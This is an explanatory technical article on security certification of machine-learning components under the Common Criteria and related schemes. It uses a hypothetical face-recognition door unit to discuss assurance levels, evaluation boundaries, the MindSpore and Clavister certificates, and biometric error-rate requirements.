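# Security certification of machine-learning components under high-assurance standards

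## What a security certificate claims and what evidence it rests on

A security certificate is a public statement that an independent laboratory has examined one version of an IT product against a written set of security requirements, and that the product met them. Governments ask for certificates when they buy firewalls, smart cards, operating systems and other equipment whose internals they cannot inspect themselves. The main international standard for these examinations is the Common Criteria, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish as ISO/IEC 15408. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, lists the checks that evaluators carry out.

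The Common Criteria standard was developed for products that engineers specify, design and program by hand. Some products now also contain a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The standard requires the developer to supply a specification, a design, an implementation and test results that all describe the same behaviour. Some of these are hard to produce for a trained model, and the difficulty depends on how deeply the buyer wants the product examined.

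A hypothetical camera unit controls the door of a government data centre. An employee shows a badge and looks into the camera, and the unit opens the door if the face matches the badge holder's. The data centre requires that the unit accept at most 1 stranger in 1,000 attempts.

### How a learned component works

When an employee enrols, a neural network in the unit converts a photograph of their face into a list of a few hundred numbers, which the unit stores. At the door, the network converts a new camera image in the same way, and ordinary software computes a score for how close the two lists are. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the door opens.

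The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and there may be millions of them. A program, rather than the developers, sets the weights. It uses training data that the developers collect, here photographs of many people labeled to show which ones are of the same person. The program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network produces close lists of numbers for pictures of the same person and distant lists for pictures of different people. Using the finished network on new images is called inference. The weights and the software that runs them together make up a learned component.

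No one writes down a rule about faces at any point in this process. In a PIN lock, a line of code compares the digits entered with the digits stored, and a reviewer who reads that line can see that a wrong PIN never opens the door. A reviewer who reads the camera unit's inference code learns only that the unit multiplies, adds and compares. The unit's behaviour depends on its weights, and the same code with other weights might admit everybody. No reviewer can tell from the weights which strangers the door will admit. A learned component also makes mistakes when nothing in it is broken, which is why the data centre's requirement includes an error rate.

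### Who does what in an evaluation

The developer decides which part of the product to submit, writes the security claims and assembles the evidence for them. It also chooses and pays the laboratory. Security economists have long criticised this arrangement because a developer has reason to prefer a lenient laboratory. Patel (2026), an engineer who used to carry out evaluations, reports in *SoK*, a study of how they go wrong, that they take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

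The laboratory reads the documents, sets up the product by following the developer's guide, runs tests, and looks for ways to break in. It records a verdict and the supporting evidence for every check in an unpublished technical report.

A national scheme reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Germany's information security office (BSI) and its French counterpart (ANSSI) run two of the best-known schemes. More than thirty countries belong to the arrangement for recognising one another's certificates.

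The buyer can read two documents, the developer's claims and the scheme's certification report. The certificate holds only under conditions that someone at the buyer's site has to put in place.

### The Security Target and its requirements

Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) bases the whole evaluation on two properties that owners need in the security controls they rely on. A control must be sufficient, meaning that it counters the threat if it does what its maker claims. It must also be correct, meaning that it does what its maker claims.

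The developer argues for sufficiency in the Security Target, the document against which the laboratory evaluates the product. The developer first defines the boundary of the evaluation target, the part of the product that the laboratory will examine (the standard calls it the Target of Evaluation). The developer then describes the security problem, including the threats. The standard defines a threat as an adverse action by an agent on an asset. Here, the threat is that a stranger with a stolen badge gets in to the servers. The developer sets objectives to counter each threat, some for the evaluation target and some for its surroundings, and translates those for the evaluation target into two groups of requirements.

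Functional requirements state what the product must do or refuse to do. An example is "The unit shall keep the door closed to strangers, with at most 1 wrong acceptance in 1,000 attempts", though the developer would have to phrase it in the standardised language of Part 2, which is meant to make claims precise and comparable. Assurance requirements state what evidence the developer must supply and how the laboratory must check it, for example by repeating a sample of the developer's tests.

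A component with a known error rate can still counter a threat under the standard, because countering a threat includes diminishing it, for example by making an attack less likely to succeed. The Security Target may include assumptions about the surroundings, such as that a guard stops people from wedging the door open, and the laboratory treats these as true without testing them. It may not include assumptions about the behaviour of the evaluation target, so a developer who places the face-matching model inside the boundary cannot list the model's accuracy as an assumption.

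When many products do the same job, a government or an industry group can write a Protection Profile, a reusable set of threats and requirements for the whole category. Its functional requirements must not depend on any particular technical solution. For example, a profile for doors that unlock by face verification could specify the error rate but could not require a neural network.

The scheme determines which edition of the standard a laboratory applies, and in spring 2026 the schemes were one edition behind ISO and IEC, which published a new edition that April and May. The changes are modest. The foreword to Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists revised terminology, closer alignment with ISO/IEC 18045, more accurate rules for modular profiles, and corrections. Part 3 restores one developer obligation that the previous edition omitted.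 Part 5, which defines the assurance levels, is free from ISO/IEC. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), has the same requirements for each level as the 2022 text.

The schemes work from CC:2022, the version that their recognition arrangement publishes. At the end of March 2026, Common Criteria's *Publications* page listed it as the version to use, together with mandatory errata. The October 2025 issue of the errata is Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, also lists CC:2022. In October 2026, Patel described the standard as still moving to CC:2022. A developer starting an evaluation now should expect to use the 2022 text with errata, and should confirm this with the scheme before signing a contract. Until the end of 2027, schemes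 also accept Security Targets that build on version 3.1 profiles.

### The seven assurance levels

The practice of grading evaluations goes back to the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which the US Department of Defense issued in 1983 and revised in 1985. Its classes ran from D (minimal protection) to A1 (verified design), and each class fixed both the security features of a system and the depth of evidence for them. No class suited a buyer who wanted deep evidence about a product with few features. In 1991, four European governments issued criteria that separated features from evidence, and the Common Criteria, first published in 1996, kept them separate.

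A developer can combine any functional requirements with any of seven standard packages of assurance requirements, EAL1 to EAL7. The level indicates how deeply the laboratory examines the product, so a product can hold a high level with trivial security claims or a low level despite being well protected.

| Level | Name in the standard | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its specification and reads the guidance, if need be without the developer's help |
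| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies a basic design and its own test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Tests cover the security functions more fully, and the developer shows how it protects its development environment |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The developer supplies a modular design and the source code of the security functions |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Specification and design use a notation with fixed rules |
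| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model covers selected security policies |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Part of the specification and design is itself mathematical, and the laboratory confirms all the developer's tests |

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) estimates that EAL4 is the highest level a developer is likely to reach with an existing product line at reasonable cost. A product at EAL5 was probably designed to meet that level. Usage of the term "high assurance" varies, but EAL5 is a sensible minimum because it adds requirements for both structured design evidence and resistance to more capable attackers.

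Comparing the component tables shows that EAL5 raises or adds seven requirements over EAL4. The specification and the design must be semiformal, that is, written in a notation with restricted syntax and defined meaning, such as a state diagram with strict rules. The internals must be well structured, and tests must reach down to individual modules. The developer must follow coding standards and keep its development tools under version control. The laboratory must search for weaknesses methodically, and the product must withstand attackers with moderate attack potential, where attack potential is a score for the effort that an attack needs.

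EAL6 changes ten requirements. The changes include a formal (mathematical) model of selected security policies, a complete mapping between the design and the source code, minimally complex internals, and resistance to attackers with high attack potential. EAL7 changes five more. It adds formal specification, a formal high-level design, testing down to the source code, and a life-cycle model with measurements. According to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function suited to extensive formal analysis.

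Much of this concerns design. Requiring internals of minimal complexity makes sense for a lock controller of a few thousand lines, but it is far from clear what that would mean for a network of millions of weights. Anyone may add requirements to a level, with a justification, but the standard does not allow a claim such as "EAL5 minus one component". If the developer of the door unit cannot supply a required piece of evidence for the model, it has to claim a lower level or redraw the boundary. The 2022 edition also allows different parts of a product to carry different assurance requirements on top of a common set, and its example is a family of biometric authentication devices.

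### Four kinds of evidence

The seven levels draw on 26 families of assurance requirements, with names such as ADV_FSP and ATE_DPT that can obscure their purpose. Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* divides assurance more simply, into four kinds that follow the life of a product. Policy assurance is evidence that the security requirements are complete, consistent and technically sound. Design assurance is evidence that the design is sufficient to meet those requirements. Implementation assurance is evidence that the finished product is consistent with them, and operational assurance is evidence that the product continues to meet them through installation, configuration and daily use.

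The standard does not sort its classes in this way, but they fall into place without much force.

| Evidence about | Classes in the standard | For the door unit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | ASE (Security Target evaluation), APE (Protection Profile evaluation) | The limit of 1 in 1,000, and the reasoning that connects it to the threat of an intruder |
| Design | ADV (development) | A description of the path from camera image to lock, including where the threshold applies |
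| Implementation | ATE (tests), AVA (vulnerability assessment), ALC (life-cycle support) | Test records, attempts to fool the camera, and a record of which weights went into which version |
| Operation | AGD (guidance documents), ALC_FLR (flaw remediation) | An installation guide with the permitted lighting and threshold, and a procedure for reporting and repairing faults |

The fit is imperfect. The laboratory's review of source code belongs to the ADV class, although it is evidence about the implementation. The table also omits two classes in Part 3, ACE for combinations of profiles and ACO for products composed of already evaluated parts. Flaw remediation matters more in practice. No assurance level includes it, so a product can reach EAL7 without any evidence that its developer has a procedure for repairing faults, though many developers add flaw remediation voluntarily.

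Each kind of evidence depends on the ones before it. Excellent test results for the wrong requirement do little to help the data centre. For conventional products, laboratories also get much of their confidence from comparing one kind of evidence with another. Patel gives an example from network equipment in which a Security Target lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods), and the evaluator tests each one on the real device and finds only nine. The evaluator could check the whole claim because it was a finite list. The door unit has no list of faces that it will reject, so a laboratory can only sample strangers and estimate how often the unit rejects them.

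Patel also notes that evaluators find a correct refusal harder to document than a success. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the device closed the connection but not why. With a conventional product, the evaluator can look for the reason in the design or the source code. A learned component makes the difficulty worse. When the door unit turns a stranger away, the only reason on record is a score below the threshold, and the evaluator cannot learn from the design documents why the network produced that score.

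### From evidence to a claim: the security case

A pile of test records does not amount to a conclusion. Somebody has to argue that the records support the claim, and under what conditions. A security case is a document that sets this argument out: it links a security claim to the evidence for it and to the assumptions that it needs. Security engineers took the form from safety cases, which operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have long had to write. A very small one for the door unit could read:

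- Claim: the unit opens for at most 1 in 1,000 strangers who present another person's badge.
- Evidence: in 3,000 independent attempts by strangers, the unit never opened.
- Assumption: the strangers and the lighting in the test resemble those at the real door.

A statistical argument connects the first two lines. If the true rate of wrong acceptance were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no wrong acceptances in 3,000 attempts would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5 per cent, and for any higher rate it would be smaller. A laboratory can check the arithmetic in a minute and the test records in a few days. The laboratory will find it harder to check the assumption that the test represents real use. If the developer recruited all the strangers from its own office, or ran the test under studio lamps, 3,000 attempts without a wrong acceptance show rather little about the data centre at night.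 The argument does not cover a stranger who wears a mask of the badge holder's face, so that attack needs a separate claim and its own evidence.

The Common Criteria does not ask for a document called a security case. The nearest equivalent is the rationale in the Security Target, where the developer traces every threat to at least one objective and every objective back to something in the security problem, and justifies each connection. The rationale covers only sufficiency. The evidence for correctness is in the laboratory's report, which the buyer does not see. A security case combines the argument for sufficiency with the evidence for correctness, which is useful for a learned component because so much depends on whether the test conditions match the real ones.

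### What the certificate claims

The certificate makes a narrow claim, and Patel gives its general form. For the door unit, it would state roughly that an accredited laboratory examined this version of the unit, with these settings, against the requirements in its Security Target, using the methods of ISO/IEC 18045, and that a national scheme reviewed the laboratory's work. For a product with a learned component, "this version" has to include the exact weights, because retraining can change how a network behaves without any change to the code.

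A security certificate does not claim that the product is free of vulnerabilities. Researchers found ROCA, a flaw in the way certain security chips generated encryption keys, in products certified at high assurance levels. Others defeated a certified PIN-entry terminal with a small hole in the case and a paperclip. These cases show that certified products can fail badly, but not how often they do.

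The certificate also does not cover anything outside the evaluation boundary or any configuration other than the evaluated one. If an administrator at the data centre lowers the matching threshold to shorten the queue, the certificate no longer applies to the installed unit. It does not cover the next software version either, and it becomes outdated as attacks improve, even if the product stays the same.

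The developer also chooses which threats to consider. Common Criteria takes the description of the security problem as a starting point and does not cover how the developer arrived at it. Evaluators can object to assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product. But if the Security Target for a face-recognition door lock omits masks and printed photographs, the lock can be certified after a flawless evaluation even if a printed photograph opens it.

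ISO/IEC warns in the introduction to the 2026 edition that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results". An evaluation is meaningful only for the properties the laboratory examined and the methods it used. Methods for evaluating firewalls are mature enough that a buyer can mostly take them for granted, but the buyer of a learned component has to ask what the laboratory did to the model, and the answer may not be in the published documents. The authority responsible for the data centre still decides whether to put the unit into service at a particular site, a decision known in the standard as accreditation, and has to judge the guards, lighting and badge procedures by other means.

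## Choosing a certification scheme and deciding whether the model is inside the boundary

The Common Criteria is one of several ways to get an independent assessment of a product with a learned component. The European Union, standards bodies and commercial assessors now offer others with similar names. Some cover a product, others cover how a company works, and one is a legal duty with no certificate of its own. A developer therefore has to choose a scheme that fits the claim the buyer needs, then decide whether the model is in the part of the product to be assessed.

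### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | How deep | High-assurance claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product | A licensed laboratory, reviewed by a national scheme | EAL1 to EAL7 | Yes, from EAL5 |
| EUCC, "substantial" | One version of a product | An accredited laboratory and a certification body | Attackers with basic attack potential | No |
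| EUCC, "high" | One version of a product | The same, with a national authority's authorisation | Attackers above basic, up to high attack potential | Yes, in its upper part |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems over their whole life | The supplier or operator, or an assessor whom a buyer asks for | A baseline of 13 principles | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | The provider, or for some biometric systems an independent body | An "appropriate" level of cybersecurity | No |
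| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | Policies and procedures | No |
| British Standards Institution, biometric AI | A high-risk biometric system | The institution (pilot) | Documents, quality management and, where applicable, model and data | No |
| British Standards Institution, language models | A finished application | The institution | Performance tests | No |
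| British Standards Institution, AI risk | A product, model or module | The institution | How the developer finds and controls risks | No |

The last column depends on whether a scheme requires the developer to disclose the design and evaluators to attack the product with a stated amount of effort. A high-assurance scheme must set both requirements, and only the Common Criteria and the European scheme built on it do.

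EUCC, the European scheme, uses the same requirements and evaluation method as the Common Criteria. Viou (2026), a strategist at the firewall maker Fortinet, writes in the note *EUCC* that European certification has entered its operational phase. He adds that a January 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act, the law behind the scheme, aims to speed up the adoption and maintenance of such schemes.

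The EU regulation that created EUCC in 2024 ties its two assurance levels to the Part 3 requirement on vulnerability analysis. "Substantial" covers only attackers with basic attack potential. "High" starts one grade above that, which is the grade used for EAL4, so a buyer cannot conclude from an "EUCC high" certificate that the product reached EAL5 and has to check the assurance package. The regulation also restricts certification against the top two grades of attacker, which EAL5 and above require, to product types for which the Union has agreed evaluation methods or a listed Protection Profile. Other products are eligible only in exceptional, justified cases. A door that recognises faces would probably need such an exception.

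A separate problem is that other countries may not recognise a certificate. *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) sets out the limits for certificates from the Dutch scheme. Members of the worldwide arrangement recognise one another's certificates up to EAL2 with flaw remediation, or those that exactly follow a collaborative Protection Profile. A European agreement covered higher levels, but above EAL4 it applied only to products in specific technical domains. Foreign authorities may therefore have no obligation to accept an EAL5 certificate, even if it is sound.

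The other schemes can still be useful. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, wrote EN 304 223 for systems that use deep neural networks. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes its requirements, which run from secure design through deployment and maintenance to end of life. They address data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and other risks that a firewall evaluator would have no reason to look for. The door's developer could use the standard as a checklist when listing the threats in its Security Target, but conformity with a baseline is little evidence that the door would resist a capable attacker.

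Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This duty does not yet apply. Biometric Update's "BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management" reports that an amending law moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

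Harmonised standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms that an assessor can check. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in June 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as providing objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves a particular vulnerability-related goal. The attacks in its scope include adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model err. A quality management standard, EN 18286, came out in July. According to the British Standards Institution's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), it provides a presumption of conformity with the Act. Such a presumption takes legal effect only when the European Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and it applies only to the duties that the standard covers.

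The door unit may not be subject to the duty. Point 1 of Annex III lists remote biometric identification, certain kinds of biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and it excludes verification used solely to confirm that people are who they claim to be, which is all the door unit does. Its developer would still have to check point 2, which covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, because a government data centre may count as such infrastructure. If the Act does apply, Article 42 allows a certificate under a European cybersecurity scheme to give a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. An EUCC certificate for a door unit with the model outside the boundary would not cover attacks on the model.

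The British Standards Institution, which is unrelated to Germany's BSI, announced three assessments on 14 October 2026. The first follows the AI Act's procedure for high-risk biometric systems. The institution obtained temporary Dutch accreditation for this work in March (British Standards Institution, 2026), but it is not yet a notified body, an assessor whose verdict has legal force, so for now the service only prepares customers for the formal assessment. The second measures whether a language-model application gives correct and consistent answers, so it does not apply to the door unit. The third could apply, because it certifies how the developer manages the risks of one product, against ISO/IEC 23894 and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. The institution also certifies organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, and Biometric Update warns that such services are not interchangeable.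 A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing its AI projects well and still sell a door unit that accepts a printed photograph.

### How far the Common Criteria has adapted to AI

The data centre's operator wants a claim about strangers and attackers at one particular door, so the developer will end up using the Common Criteria, directly or through EUCC. Neither the 2022 nor the 2026 edition includes guidance on how an evaluator should treat a file of model weights. The ISO/IEC 26160 project is meant to fill that gap.

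ISO/IEC plans AI-specific application notes for the assurance requirements in Part 3 and for the work units in ISO/IEC 18045, which are the individual checks that an evaluator performs and records. The document's published scope also includes considering a new class of functional requirements for AI. An application note explains how to apply a requirement to a kind of product without changing the requirement. For example, a note could settle whether the duty to hand over source code extends to the weights, the training program or the training data. At present, each laboratory has to agree on such questions with its scheme, so the answers may differ between laboratories.

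The 26160 project is young. It grew out of a study that the responsible working group began in April 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3_LIAISON_STATEMENT_TO_CCUF_Nurnberg_March_2026* (2026), a letter to the Common Criteria Users Forum. The same study produced ISO/IEC 25959, on scoring attacks against image recognition. Voting on the proposal for 26160 closed on 16 November 2025, and ISO/IEC began the project on 3 February 2026. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), the group then asked five editors from Germany, the United States, South Korea and China for a first working draft by 12 June, with comments due by 31 July. In June, ISO/IEC listed the project at stage 20.00 (registration of a new project) and noted that the working group had prepared a draft.

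A working draft must still go through a committee draft and a public enquiry before publication. For two other standards that the same group is revising, the timetable allows 17 and 25 months from first working draft to publication. At that pace, ISO/IEC 26160 would appear between November 2027 and July 2028, though it may take longer because it is a new standard rather than a revision. A developer who needs a certificate before it is published cannot rely on it.

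National schemes are working on their own approaches. The programme of the annual Common Criteria conference (ICCC), which ended in Rome on 1 October 2026, included a proposal by the French scheme for evaluating products that integrate AI and a separate proposal for an AI Protection Profile. Before signing with a laboratory, a developer would do well to ask the scheme which approach it will accept.

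### Two certificates and what they left out

Schemes have already certified products that use machine learning. In two cases, much depended on where the developer drew the boundary.

Huawei's MindSpore, an open-source library for training and running neural networks, has certificates for versions 1.2 and 1.9, but neither reaches high assurance. TÜV Rheinland Nederland certified version 1.2 at EAL2 with flaw remediation, and sec-certs, a public database of certificates, lists that certificate as valid from April 2022 to April 2027. The MindSpore project announced the certification under the headline "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+". Version 1.9 reached EAL4 with flaw remediation on 15 April 2024, and the sec-certs entry *Huawei MindSpore 1.9* lists its certificate as valid for five years from that date.

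The security claims in *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (Liu and Jin, 2024) concern a single threat, an attacker who alters a picture so that it looks the same to a person but the model misclassifies it. MindArmour, a companion library, can produce such pictures and retrain a model on them so that it misclassifies fewer of them. The claims cover these two functions for image-classification models. They do not cover applications that define and train a model with MindSpore or that use a trained model on new data. Liu and Jin write that the evaluation deals with attacking and hardening models in general, "not the individual models themselves".

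Part 2 of the standard has no functional requirement for any of this, so the developer wrote its own class, with one family for attacks and one for defences. Each requirement names a technique, a kind of network and an accuracy figure. The accuracy figures came from Huawei's own test runs. For an attack, let *x* be the share of altered pictures that the network still classified correctly in Huawei's run. The attack counts as effective if, in the evaluation, that share stays below

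*x* + 0.2 × (1 − *x*).

In one test, a small network for handwritten digits got 98.7 per cent of ordinary pictures right but only 37.7 per cent of altered ones, which gives a pass mark of 50.1 per cent. For a defence, the pass mark is 0.8 times the accuracy that Huawei measured after hardening. On a set of small colour photographs, one attack cut a larger network's accuracy from 94.9 per cent to zero. Hardening raised its accuracy on attacked pictures to 43.6 per cent, so a hardened network would pass with anything above 34.8 per cent and could misread almost two thirds of the attacked pictures.

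Meeting these pass marks shows that the software performs roughly the same in the laboratory as it did at Huawei. That is a defensible aim for a library, because a library does not itself control access to anything and its developers cannot know what error rate an application will tolerate. The pass marks do not tell a buyer how safe a hardened model is.

Brown reports that evaluators at the laboratory, SGS Brightsight in Delft, repeated all of the developer's tests, tried MindArmour's altered pictures on other models, and attacked MindArmour's hardened models with pictures from other frameworks. The tests took six weeks and found no exploitable vulnerabilities. However, all of these models were used to test the library and were not themselves certified. If the door's developer trains its face network with MindSpore 1.9, the network will still be uncertified, even though the tool is certified.

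Three assumptions narrow the claims further: attackers cannot get into the computers that run MindSpore, the application's developer uses MindArmour properly and trains on trustworthy data, and nobody retrains the model while it is in use. Assuming trustworthy data puts data poisoning out of scope. MindInsight, a tool for visualising training, is part of the evaluation target and has its own version number in the certification report, but Liu and Jin describe it as an out-of-scope supporting tool, and none of the security functions rely on it.

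Clavister, a Swedish firewall maker, announced on 4 March 2025 that its latest "AI-powered" software, cOS Core 15, had received an EAL4+ certificate. In June, Clavister clarified that the AI functionality is not in itself part of the Security Target, the document that defines the scope of the certification. Anyone who read the Security Target in March would already have known this.

### How a boundary goes wrong

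In both cases the boundary was too narrow for a buyer who cared about the model, but wide enough for one who cared about the library or the firewall. A narrow boundary is harmful when an attack can come through something the developer left out. If the door's developer submits only the software that drives the lock, the laboratory won't test whether someone can open the door by holding a photograph in front of the camera.

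A wide boundary also has drawbacks. Everything inside it needs a specification, design documents, tests and version control at the chosen level, and changing any of it takes the product out of its evaluated configuration. If the door's developer included the rented servers on which it trains the network, it would have to document machines it does not own, and the certificate would lapse whenever the provider replaced one. The standard's requirements on the development environment are a better place to cover such equipment. Training belongs inside the boundary only if the product itself trains after delivery, for example by adjusting its weights to the employees who pass through the door each day.

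A fixed evaluation target is hard to define for products that depend on remote services or keep learning. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 is studying whether the concept still suits cloud services and AI, and one option is to redefine it. Any change would appear in the next revision of the standard, too late for anyone who has to draw a boundary this year.

The third error is the hardest to spot because the boundary looks sensible on the diagram, but the assumptions exclude what it was meant to protect. The rule against assuming that the model is accurate applies only when the model is inside the boundary. If the model is outside, its accuracy becomes an assumption about the environment, which the laboratory will take as true. The certificate would then confirm that the door opens for the right people, provided that the model has identified them correctly. An evaluator can object that the assumption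 is unrealistic, but the developer will have test results showing that the model is usually right.

A buyer can test for this by imagining that whatever an assumption relies on fails in the worst plausible way, then checking how much of the claim still holds. If the firewall's AI function returned nonsense, the certified filtering rules should still hold. But a certificate that assumed the door's face model was accurate would provide no assurance if the model approved everybody.

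### Three boundaries for the door

The door unit on the wall beside the entrance consists of a camera, a badge reader and a controller, a small computer wired to the lock. The learned component turns the camera image into numbers, and ordinary code does the rest, from scoring to releasing the lock. The controller also keeps a log, has a screen for administrators, and accepts updates, including new weights. The weights stay fixed between updates. The lock, the guard and the office that issues badges are not part of the unit.

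| Boundary | What the certificate can claim | What the buyer must take care of | Hardest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole unit | At most 1 stranger in 1,000 gets in | Lock, guard, badge office, lighting | Design of the network; tests that resemble real use |
| The learned component alone | At most 1 in 1,000 pairs of pictures of different people scores above the threshold | Everything between the score and the lock, and everything in front of the camera | The same, with little else to lean on |
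| The unit without the learned component, whose score counts as an untrusted input | The lock obeys its rules whatever the score is | The accuracy of face matching | Separation between the learned component and the lock |

Only a boundary around the **whole unit** gives the data centre the statement it asked for. The laboratory can stand strangers in front of the camera, try masks, and check that nobody can lower the threshold without authority. However, the learned component then has to meet every assurance requirement in the package. Under the 2022 edition, the developer can claim deeper assurance for the code that drives the lock than for the learned component. But the limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on both, so the evidence for it is no deeper than the evidence for the learned component.

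Putting only the learned component inside the boundary is the worst of the three choices for high assurance. A company that sells face matching to many door makers might prefer it, since each maker could build on the same certificate. But the certificate would support only a claim about scores. The camera and the controller are outside the boundary, so the evaluation doesn't cover a mask in front of the lens or a controller that ignores the score. To make a claim about the door, the maker needs a second evaluation of the assembled product. Semiformal design and well-structured internals are also hard to show for the learned component, and this boundary leaves out the parts for which they are easy to show.

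The developer can treat the score as an untrusted input and design the controller on the assumption that any score may be wrong or come from an attacker. The certificate can then guarantee that the lock never opens without a valid badge, that the controller blocks a badge after three failures, and that it logs every opening. It cannot guarantee the 1 in 1,000 figure using an untrusted score, but it can if the data centre accepts a keypad. The unit would assign each employee a random four-digit PIN and open only if badge, face and PIN all pass. Even if the model approves every face, a stranger with a stolen badge then has a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, and 3 in 10,000 before the badge is blocked. This calculation assumes that the stranger has not watched the employee type the PIN. The laboratory can check the rest with conventional methods.

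The arrangement works only if the learned component cannot bypass the rules. Inference software is large, often comes from third parties, and processes pictures that an attacker can choose. If a malformed picture lets the attacker take control of that software, and the software has access to the wire that releases the lock, the certified claim about badges and PINs no longer holds. The developer therefore has to put the software on a separate processor, or behind memory protection that the laboratory examines, with a single narrow channel for the score. The buyer also has no assurance that staff can get in. A model that rejects everyone would lock them out without breaching any certified claim, so the guard needs a key.

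With the third boundary, today's methods can achieve high assurance, because everything inside it is the kind of software and hardware the standard was written for. The face check still makes intrusion harder, but it does not count towards the certification. If the data centre insists on opening the door by badge and face alone, the model has to go inside the boundary, and the developer has to write a requirement for it that a laboratory can test.

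## Writing security requirements that a trained model can be tested against

Most functional requirements in Common Criteria evaluations can be reduced to a list that an evaluator can check item by item, such as the cipher suites of a network device. The door unit's neural network has no such list, because it produces an output for any picture. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

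Patel finds it unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories) should specify, or what a prescribed test would look like. A classifier's typical failures come from inputs an attacker has altered or conditions that differ from the training data. Evaluators discover these failures, which nobody can specify in advance.

The lists are less complete than they look, though. Patel also says that evaluators of conventional products offer each cipher suite alone and switch each policy on alone, so no prescribed test covers the combinations. Evaluators also have to treat one successful connection as evidence that millions of later ones will succeed. They accept this because the design and the source code show that the device treats every connection in the same way. With a model, they have no such reason to extend their results to untested cases.

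If the laboratory draws its test strangers at random from a population, the result bounds the error rate for the whole population, including people the laboratory never tested. This bound does not apply to attackers, who choose their pictures deliberately. Patel's objection therefore holds for attacks, but there is an established way to write requirements about ordinary mistakes.

### Error rates in biometric evaluations

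Fingerprint readers and face-recognition systems made mistakes long before they used neural networks, and governments still wanted to certify them. Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* lists five biometric profiles issued between 2003 and 2007. Current profiles take their definitions of error from ISO/IEC 19795, the standard for testing biometric performance. *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile* (2021), from Germany's information security office (BSI), quotes these definitions.

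| Rate | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False match rate | Comparisons of different people that end in "match", divided by all comparisons of different people |
| False non-match rate | Comparisons of a person with their own stored data that end in "no match", divided by all such comparisons |
| False accept rate | Transactions with a false claim of identity that the system accepts, divided by all transactions with a false claim |
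| False reject rate | Transactions with a true claim that the system rejects, divided by all transactions with a true claim |

A transaction may consist of several attempts. The data centre's limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to each attempt, so if the unit allows three attempts before it blocks a badge, a stranger's chance of getting in can be as high as 3 in 1,000. A requirement that gives only "an error rate of 0.1 per cent" leaves the laboratory to guess whether the buyer meant the rate per attempt or per transaction.

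A requirement also has to limit both false matches and false non-matches. BSI notes that a developer can easily bring the false match rate close to zero by moving the threshold and accepting more false non-matches.

*Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC 19989-1, 2020) standardised the wording of such requirements. It adds functional requirements for biometrics to those in the Common Criteria, and evaluator activities to those in ISO/IEC 18045. Its requirement for biometric verification is a sentence with blanks for the body feature, the maximum false match or false accept rate, and the maximum false non-match or false reject rate. For the door unit, the developer could enter "face", a false match rate of 0.1 per cent and a false non-match rate of 5 per cent.

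A Protection Profile can go further and set numerical limits on error rates. The latest draft of the *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) does this for phones and other mobile devices that their owners unlock with a face or finger. It comes from the Biometrics Security international Technical Community (Biometric iTC), a group of companies, agencies, laboratories and academics. The developer's claimed false match or false accept rate must be at most 0.01 per cent (1 in 10,000), and the claimed false non-match or false reject rate at most 5 per cent. For each rate, the upper end of a confidence interval of at least 80 per cent must also be within the limit, so a test with too few people fails even if it records no errors.

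Biometric iTC also cites other figures as guidance. A 2017 NIST identity guideline requires a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower. ISO/IEC 29156 suggests false accept rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for basic, medium and high levels of authentication assurance. The data centre's limit matches the NIST figure but is ten times the cap for unlocking a phone. The developer should raise this difference with the data centre before anyone recruits test subjects.

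Biometric iTC also prescribes how to test each requirement. It sets out the evaluation activities in a companion document to an earlier version of the module, and expects the product to pass if the evaluator completes them all successfully. An evaluator who wants to fail the product anyway has to justify why the activities were insufficient. So both of Patel's questions already have an answer for face verification, as long as the stranger only shows their own face.

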